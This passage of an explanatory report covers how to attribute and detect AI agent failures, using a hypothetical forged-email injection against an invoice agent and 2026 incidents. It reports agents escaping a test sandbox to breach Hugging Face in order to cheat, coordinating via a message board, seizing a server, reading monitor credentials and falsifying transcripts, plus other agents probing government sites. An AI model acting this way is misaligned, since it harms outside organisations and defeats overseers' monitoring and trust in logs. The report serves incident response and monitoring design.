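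Outsiders often lack the information to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the exploit in which a hidden command in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Public advisories established that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and the outgoing data, but not why the model followed the command. It may have mistaken the command for a user's request, which would be an error of understanding, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, though written reasoning can leave out what influenced an action.

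Even a developer with full access can struggle to identify a system factor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

### Which log entry separates the explanations

The trace of the faulty run has seven entries. Entry 2 is the email, entry 4 is the supplier database's reply, entry 5 is the change of account, and entry 6 is the payment.

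| Explanation | What the trace would contain | What it does contain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool matched the wrong record | Entry 4 returns another company's details, or entry 6 pays an account that differs from the record | Entry 4 returns the packaging supplier's account ending 3046, as in the contract; entry 6 pays the account then on record |
| Someone stored a false number weeks earlier | Entry 4 already returns the account ending 7719, or the agent reads a note containing that number | Entry 4 returns 3046, and the agent reads no notes |
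| The email supplied the false number | 7719 first appears in entry 2, and the record changes afterwards | Exactly this |

Entry 4 is the most useful for telling the possible causes apart. At 10:13:58 the database still held the right account for the right supplier, which rules out both a matching fault and an account number planted there earlier. The agent replaced the account five seconds later. If the agent had kept notes, memory poisoning would have remained possible until someone checked which notes it had read during the run.

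The trace can't show whether the model acted because the email requested an update or because the standing instruction was enough once a new number appeared on the invoice.

### Replaying the run with one change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trace can't establish what caused a failure, because it shows what accompanied the failure but not whether the failure would have happened without it. They propose restoring the system to a point during the run, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the same agent continue.

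Reading many traces doesn't solve the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of agent-safety tests in which 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, and 84.6% of all the test tasks used that route. The high share of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference. Similarly, if nine in ten fraudulent changes at the wholesaler come by email, a manager should first check what share of all changes come by email.

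For the invoice, the wholesaler could restore a test system to its state just before the email arrived and run each version 20 times. Suppose it gets these results:

| What changes | Runs in which the agent overwrites the account number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 of 20 |
| The genuine invoice replaces the forged email | 0 of 20 |
| A harmless note of the same length replaces the request for an update, but the invoice keeps the false number | 14 of 20 |
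| The standing instruction to keep supplier details current is removed | 6 of 20 |
| The database rejects account numbers that no clerk has confirmed | 0 of 20 |

The forged email was necessary for the loss, but the request in it may have mattered little. If the request had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 19 and 14 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The standing instruction mattered much more. In this example, the attack worked mainly by giving a false number to an agent that already had instructions to copy such numbers.

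The unchanged replay in the first row is essential. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system that used no language model and whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final outcome was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The wholesaler should therefore compare its unchanged replay with the original trace step by step.

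The wholesaler also has to start the replay before the agent changed the database record, or restore the record as well as removing the email. If it started the replay after entry 5 and removed only the email, the agent would find a false number in the database with no email to explain it, so the replay would test a situation that never occurred.

Inherited data can have a large effect by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents worked on several bugs in succession. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. The wholesaler could similarly test for a number planted weeks earlier by replaying the same invoice with a clean supplier record.

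It also helps to keep a piece of text identical but change its apparent source. In one study, the rate at which the model explicitly corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claim was moved between the model's own reasoning and a message from a user, tool or memory. The wholesaler could present the false account number as coming from a clerk, to test whether the agent's behavior depends on who supplied it.

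Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs, so the example uses 20 runs of each version. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the wholesaler can only test its successor, and a different result might be caused by the change of model.

### Repairing a flaw and an attack together

In this example, the replays show that the loss required both the forged email and a database that accepted new account numbers without a clerk's confirmation, so the investigation should record both as causes.

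*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets reviewers record a primary cause of a failure and any contributing causes. It also distinguishes bad choices by the agent from missing rules in the system. If an AI travel agent proposes a purchase above a limit that the software represents correctly, the fault lies mainly with the agent, but if nobody gave the system a valid rule, that omission may be the cause. At the wholesaler, nobody had written a rule about changes of bank, so reviewers who blamed only the model's judgement would miss the easiest repair, which is to add that rule.

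That repair is the rule in the last row of the table. The wholesaler should also rewrite the standing instruction, restore the correct account number and tell the packaging supplier that someone has access to its mailbox. If the agent keeps notes, a technician should delete any that mention the false account.

Then the wholesaler retests with the forged email, a version sent from the supplier's real address, and an invoice with a sister company's account in the footer. None of these should change the record. A genuine change of bank should reach a clerk, and ordinary invoices should go through as before. If the wholesaler had only rewritten the instruction, 20 runs without a failure would prove little, because the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The wholesaler can test a rule in the database directly by trying to enter an unconfirmed number.

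### Why the decisive error is hard to find

Researchers who automate this work usually look for the decisive error, which *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. In the invoice run, this is entry 5. Sending the payment elsewhere at entry 6 would also have saved the money, but entry 5 came first.

The trouble may begin before the decisive error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs, separately marks the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to failure. If the model had written "the supplier has changed banks" before it called the database, that sentence could be the origin and the call could be the decisive error. An investigator can't just pick the first mistake, because agents recover from many of them.

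In a long trace, the decisive error can come long before the first visible symptom. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran coding agents from many points in 47 failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In one 51-step run, the decisive step was step 12, but the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35. In seven of the 47, no such sign appeared after the agent's first edit.

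Several errors can also combine to cause a failure. Wang and colleagues describe three agents trying to find a missing character in a short program. One retrieved incomplete definitions, another passed them on without checking, and the last invented an answer. Correcting either of the first two errors would have helped but not fully solved the problem. In such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the action whose correction reduces the failure most, which here is the invented answer. Repairing only that step would leave the faulty retrieval in place.

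*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), criticises methods that assume a failure has a single cause. It also warns against confusing where a failure becomes visible, what triggered it and who is responsible for it. In the invoice case, the failure became visible when the supplier phoned, the forged email triggered it, and the wholesaler that gave the agent its permission was arguably responsible.

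Finally, replays of the same task can end differently. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, one agent that failed had about a 50% chance of success when it started the same task again, and another had only 12%. A single successful replay therefore doesn't show that the correction caused the success. In some runs, the chance of success also fell gradually, so choosing one decisive step is partly arbitrary. Separating these cases takes a lot of computing. The study used 232 to 264 continuations for each of four typical runs. Even with 32 continuations from one point, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way if the true success rate is 50%.

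### How well automated methods work

Who&When (2025) was an early benchmark for finding the responsible agent and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with both. The best method in the original tests found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that finding the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Agent-level accuracy doesn't help a wholesaler with only one agent, since it already knows which agent failed.

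Wang and colleagues compared their method, DCFA, with five earlier ones on the same benchmark. The table shows the share of decisive steps that four of the methods found, averaged across six models.

| Method | Short traces (average 8.7 steps) | Long traces (average 51.6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole trace at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Model judges one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
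| ECHO, an earlier specialised method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA first lists suspicious steps and maps how they depend on one another. Without rerunning the agent, a model then estimates how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted correctly at each nearby step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to this shortcut. DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. With the best model for each group, it scored 53.2% on short traces and 24.1% on long ones. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

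Training a model specifically to find the cause of a failure can help. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures made by replaying runs and inserting faults, and reports that it beat much larger general models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. A general model's raw internal signals seem less promising. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal representations of decisive steps differed little from those of other steps until they trained a second system to bring out the difference.

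Methods do better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a judge that could run code and examine error logs to decide whether the agent or the test was at fault when a programming task failed. Its best version reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task. At the wholesaler, a judge using a weaker model might attribute the agent's mistake to the supplier database.

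More context helps too. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify failures under MAST. Telling a small model how the agents passed messages to one another, and which failures were typical of that arrangement, raised its average F1 score from 0.173 to 0.350. A larger model's score rose only from 0.372 to 0.399.

Newer benchmarks address some of Who&When's limits, though each changes the question:

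- *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators exactly replayed part of a successful run and then inserted an error, so they know where the failure began. Real failures with several causes may be harder to untangle.
- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 runs. Qi and colleagues report that incomplete records made attribution worse on this benchmark, so a poor log hinders a model as well as a human investigator.
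- *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced MP-Bench, which accepts that experts can reasonably blame different steps and records their reasons. *MAESTRO*'s disagreeing judges suggest that models differ in the same way.

A high score can also result from lenient scoring. *DeFA* (2026), another attribution method, reports how often it finds the exact step and how often it comes within one or three steps. Coming within three steps is useful in a trace of several hundred entries, but in the invoice trace a method could do so by always guessing entry 4, because no entry is more than three steps away.

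A technician could read those seven entries in less than the five minutes or so DCFA takes per trace. Automated methods would save far more time on long traces, but they are least accurate there. At 24% accuracy, a suggested step is wrong about three times out of four, so an investigator should treat it as a place to start replaying, not as a finding.

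## Measuring and shortening the time to detection

Nobody can investigate a malfunction until someone notices it, which took 30 days at the wholesaler. To shorten the delay, a deployer has to know which steps caused it, because a better log, a monitor and an extra clerk each shorten a different step.

### The stages of delay

The table splits the packaging supplier's case into stages, on the assumption that a manager phoned the supplier at 3 p.m. on the Wednesday to warn that someone had access to its mailbox.

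| Stage | Length in the invoice case | What mainly shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action to recorded signal | Under a minute | Logging |
| Recorded signal to alert | 28 days | Monitors and outcome checks |
| Alert to recognition | 2 days | Readable traces, and staff with time to read them |
| Recognition to containment | 1 hour 46 minutes | Authority to stop the agent, and a way to work without it |
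| Recognition to notice of those affected | Nearly 5 hours | A named person who knows whom to call |

Almost all of the 30 days passed between the recorded signal and the alert. The supplier database stored the old and new account numbers as soon as the agent made the change, so a more detailed log would not have made the supplier call any sooner. Earlier detection required a person or software to check the entry. A readable trace would have helped only after the call, by saving the clerk most of the last two days.

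Logging matters more when the first stage takes up most of the delay. If the agent agrees by email to a higher price for next quarter's cartons and the scaffolding doesn't store outgoing emails, the wholesaler's first record of the mistake is an invoice that arrives three months later. No monitor there could have raised an alert before the invoice arrived.

The wholesaler can also start containing the failure before anyone is sure what went wrong. Stopping the whole agent would overload the clerks, but suspending only its permission to edit bank details would leave them about five changes a day to make by hand, if one run in a hundred changes an account. A clerk authorized to suspend that permission could have done so during the supplier's first call.

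### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the 2026 case with the most detailed public history, agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In July, they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

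The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but they did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or check its report. This section therefore relies on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside the company before 20 July.

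| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remain unaware of how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
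| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a server that the agents share | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control of the server and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own monitoring flags the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its data is affected |
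| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials found by OpenAI match ones that Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI's detection time depends on which events count as the start of the failure and as its detection. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI recognised its involvement. But an agent in a training run had tried to break into the shared server on 8 May, which makes the delay 73 days. If the team that saw the internet access in late May counts as "someone responsible", detection took about three weeks, and the company then went another eight weeks without acting on what it knew.

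Hugging Face was quicker. It noticed the intrusion within five days of the first data theft, because it published its disclosure on a Thursday and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. By then, the intruders had moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

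### Why the early signals did not stop the agents

Staff received the alert of 27 June two weeks before the intrusion and correctly identified its source. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have assumed that because they could explain the activity, they didn't need to worry about it. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so it is harder to tell when the agents have gone beyond the test.

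On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as a faulty server. They closed the weakness they had found, removed the exposed credentials and notified the server software's developer. The agents behaved as before, and they had internet access again within a day of the tests resuming. Staff had seen agents using a message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand what it meant.

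When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know which model had driven it. OpenAI read the disclosure as news about a supplier that might have lost OpenAI's data. The two companies investigated the same incident for at least a day before they compared credentials.

Responders acted on the alert of 19 July, but took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but found another version running on 29 July.

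OpenAI judges the early signals differently in two accounts published the same day. It writes in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it writes "should have".

### What OpenAI's later tests showed

OpenAI already had a system called auto-review for its coding products. A second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the agent executes it, then blocks the call or asks the user. After the incident, OpenAI tested auto-review on a set of recorded runs involved in the attack. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, so the results don't show how well auto-review distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones.

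Another kind of monitor reads the agents' written reasoning along with their actions. OpenAI was using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of its monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This claim describes how a monitor performs on an incident its developers had already studied. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this type of behaviour. The claim also covers only the stage from signal to alert. OpenAI's staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so another one a day before it would have helped only if they had responded differently.

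A monitor also needs accurate records to detect failures reliably. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive.

OpenAI's new procedures set two 30-minute targets. The first is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The second is for the most severe alerts: if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that will end a test if nobody answers.

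The second target is probably the more important change because it reverses the default. On 27 June, the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless someone can show that it is false, which the responders could not have done because the alert was real. It is less clear whether they would have rated it as severe. Both figures are goals, not results, and the 30 minutes in the first target start only when the monitor flags the activity, so that target does not cover activity the monitor misses.

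The wholesaler could adopt the same default for changes to bank details. A clerk who couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a flagged change was genuine would suspend the agent's permission to make such changes. Suspending that permission for an hour would cost the wholesaler almost nothing.

Understanding an alert can also take a long time when an agent has taken many actions. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours, and estimates that this would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

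### Who noticed first in other 2026 cases

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents tabled in parliament, which place the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which these documents contradict.

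OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. The stolen files contained no patient records. The Australian government's own security agencies had failed to notice the breach, and an inquiry is examining why.

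Outside researchers found other cases in public records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests. Amid more than 200,000 requests, the researchers found a crude, failed attempt on 17 June to hack a US Department of Education website, and they told the department on 25 September. They also found failed attempts on Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June, but do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports similar failed attempts in May on a university library in New Mexico and on Data USA, a public statistics service.

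The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster during its own tests. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, AISI tested Anthropic and OpenAI models between 25 and 28 July with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, including trying to trick real software developers into accepting malware. On the last day, AISI halted the tests within an hour of an alert about data leaving through an anonymous network. Earlier actions could therefore have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

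Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In a smaller case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

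| Case | First known wrong action | Who brought it to light | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian national archives | 28 May | Outside researchers | 123 days until the government was told | Cable and colleagues; Associated Press |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Outside researchers | 100 days until the department was told | Cable and colleagues |
| Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | OpenAI, by reviewing old runs | Up to 55 days to recognition, then 29 to notice | Information Age; Tom's Hardware |
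| Anthropic's evaluations | April | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months to public disclosure | Anadolu Agency |
| Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Anthropic | 83 days to public disclosure | Associated Press |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, through its monitoring | 5 days at most for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, through an alert | 3 days at most, then under an hour to stop | Herald Business |

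The delays aren't strictly comparable. Those for the two Anthropic cases can be measured only to the date of public disclosure, and the company may have known much earlier. Agents were still reaching outside sites in October. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events that month in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. They accessed no private data.

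This table can include only malfunctions that somebody has discovered. Those that nobody has noticed have the longest delays, so the average delay of known cases is probably too short. People also tend to find new cases once they start looking. In September, Reuters reported that agents believed to be OpenAI's had used a German wiki to exchange answers. Within hours of the report, an independent researcher found other affected sites, and the volunteers he worked with traced likely activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Another researcher, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, identified 18 previously undisclosed sites and was almost certain that more remained.

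Even after staff recognize an incident, people outside the company may not hear about it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI employees had known about the wiki for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story.

Most of these agents were also in laboratory training or tests, often with safeguards reduced or switched off, so their cases are weak evidence of how long an ordinary company would take to notice a wrong payment. The laboratories had stored records and specialist staff that a wholesaler lacks, but their agents were more capable and produced far more activity to search.

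### Reviewing a sample or checking every run

Before anything goes wrong, the wholesaler can estimate how long it would take to detect a fault. Suppose a fault affects one run in a thousand, at random. One option is for an expert to review a random 2% of runs and recognise 80% of the faults in them. Another is an outcome check that examines every run but recognises only 60% of faults.

If *b* is the share of runs with a fault, *s* is the share of runs examined and *c* is the share of the faults in those runs that are caught, the first catch takes an average of 1 / (*b* × *s* × *c*) runs. For the expert, this is 1 / (0.001 × 0.02 × 0.8), or 62,500 runs. For the outcome check, it is 1 / (0.001 × 1 × 0.6), or about 1,667.

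| | Expert reviews 2% of runs | Outcome check on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching any one fault | 1.6% | 60% |
| Average runs until the first catch | 62,500 | About 1,667 |
| Working days, at 500 runs a day | 125 | Just over 3 |
| Average number of faulty runs by then | 62.5 | 1.7 |
| Working days for a 95% chance of a catch | About 374 | About 10 |

The check is worse than the expert at recognising a fault, but it detects the problem about 37 times sooner because it examines 50 times as many runs. The expert would have to review 375 invoices a day instead of 10 to match it. These averages are measured from the start of checking, whereas detection time starts at the first wrong action, which takes an average of two working days to appear. Detection time therefore averages about 123 days for the expert and a little over one day for the check.

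Like a monitor, the expert could find faults sooner by concentrating on changes of bank account. If these make up 1% of runs and contain half of all faults, reviewing all of them and nothing else would cut the average time to the first catch from 125 working days to five and halve the work. However, the expert would never see the other half of the faults.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that every fault has the same chance of being caught. If the check catches 60% of faults because it detects only some kinds, it will miss the other kinds however many runs it examines. The wholesaler should therefore keep sending the expert a small random sample even after it installs the check. The formula also assumes that the fault recurs. If an invoice is forged only once, the expert has a 1 in 62 chance of catching it and the check has a 3 in 5 chance, and waiting longer does not improve the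 odds for either.

The total delay also includes the time before someone acts on the results. If a check runs every night but a clerk reads the results only on Fridays, waiting for the clerk may add more delay than waiting for the check.

### Evidence that monitoring shortens detection

The arithmetic shows that examining more runs should lead to earlier detection if the checks work and someone responds. Confirming this in practice would require a comparison. For example, a company could plant the same faults in two similar groups of runs, monitor only one group, and record when staff recognised each fault.

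None of the 2026 incidents provides such a comparison. The two fastest responses in the table, by Hugging Face and AISI, followed automated alerts. But the agents in those incidents were also unusually active, and data leaving a network is easier to notice than a false tip on a web form. OpenAI's estimate of an extra day's warning comes from a monitor that wasn't running at the time. Benchmarks such as *StepShield* score how early a monitor flags a problem, but they don't measure how long people then take to recognise it.

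Ordinary computer security has a longer record of measuring time to detection. The annual *M-Trends* reports from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, give the median time that intruders spend in a victim's systems before the victim learns of them. This fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. The 2024 median was 10 days when organisations discovered the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider told them.

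These figures fit the idea that monitoring helps, but they don't prove it. Criminals now often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, and the median time to detection in such cases was five days, so part of the fall reflects a change in the attackers' behaviour. Organisations that detect intruders themselves may also have better staff and simpler systems. The figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out those that nobody found. An intruder also has to do things that an employee would not, whereas the wholesaler's agent changed a bank account using its ordinary permissions.

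The evidence that logging speeds up detection is mixed. OpenAI was able to discover the Medicare breach about eight weeks later only because it had stored the runs. But the records had existed since June, and OpenAI did not find the breach until someone searched them.

The wholesaler can get better evidence about its own detection time by running drills. Once a month, without warning the clerks, a manager could have the test system produce a false change of account for a fictitious supplier and feed it into the normal reports and alerts. Payments to that supplier would be disabled. The manager would then note when the record appeared, when an alert reached someone, when that person recognised the problem and when they suspended the permission. A year's twelve results would be too few for a precise average, but enough to reveal a problem such as alerts going unread all weekend.

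### Duties to report an incident

Several laws require organisations to report incidents, and nearly all of them start the clock when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. The main rules that could apply to an agent are these:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, once the postponed rules for those systems apply | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
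| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, for critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| GDPR, in the EU and the UK | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines "undue delay" in days. Companies that have signed the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

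These rules may still have missed most of the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies to a model once a company has placed it on the market, and the main model involved was an internal model OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part, so the duty may cover some of what happened. Hugging Face's chief executive wants a law requiring companies to publish the traces of agents involved in such cases.

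Without a binding deadline, companies set their own. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, six days after its email to Australia. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication until a victim has fixed a weakness makes sense, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI's email.

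Data protection law is the most likely to apply to the wholesaler, because the wholesaler is not a model developer and probably not the provider of a high-risk system. A sole trader's account number can be personal data, though a company's usually is not. If the agent had sent a sole trader's bank details to a stranger, the breach met the threshold for notification, and a clerk recognised it on Wednesday at 10:14, the wholesaler would have until Saturday at 10:14 to notify the regulator. The 30 days before Wednesday would not count towards the deadline.

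The wholesaler should call its bank first, whatever the law requires, because a recall is more likely to succeed while the money is still in the attacker's account. It should keep a paper list of phone numbers for its suppliers, the regulator and the bank's fraud team, and name one person and a deputy to make the calls. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost a day and a half in a public inbox that staff checked only once a day.
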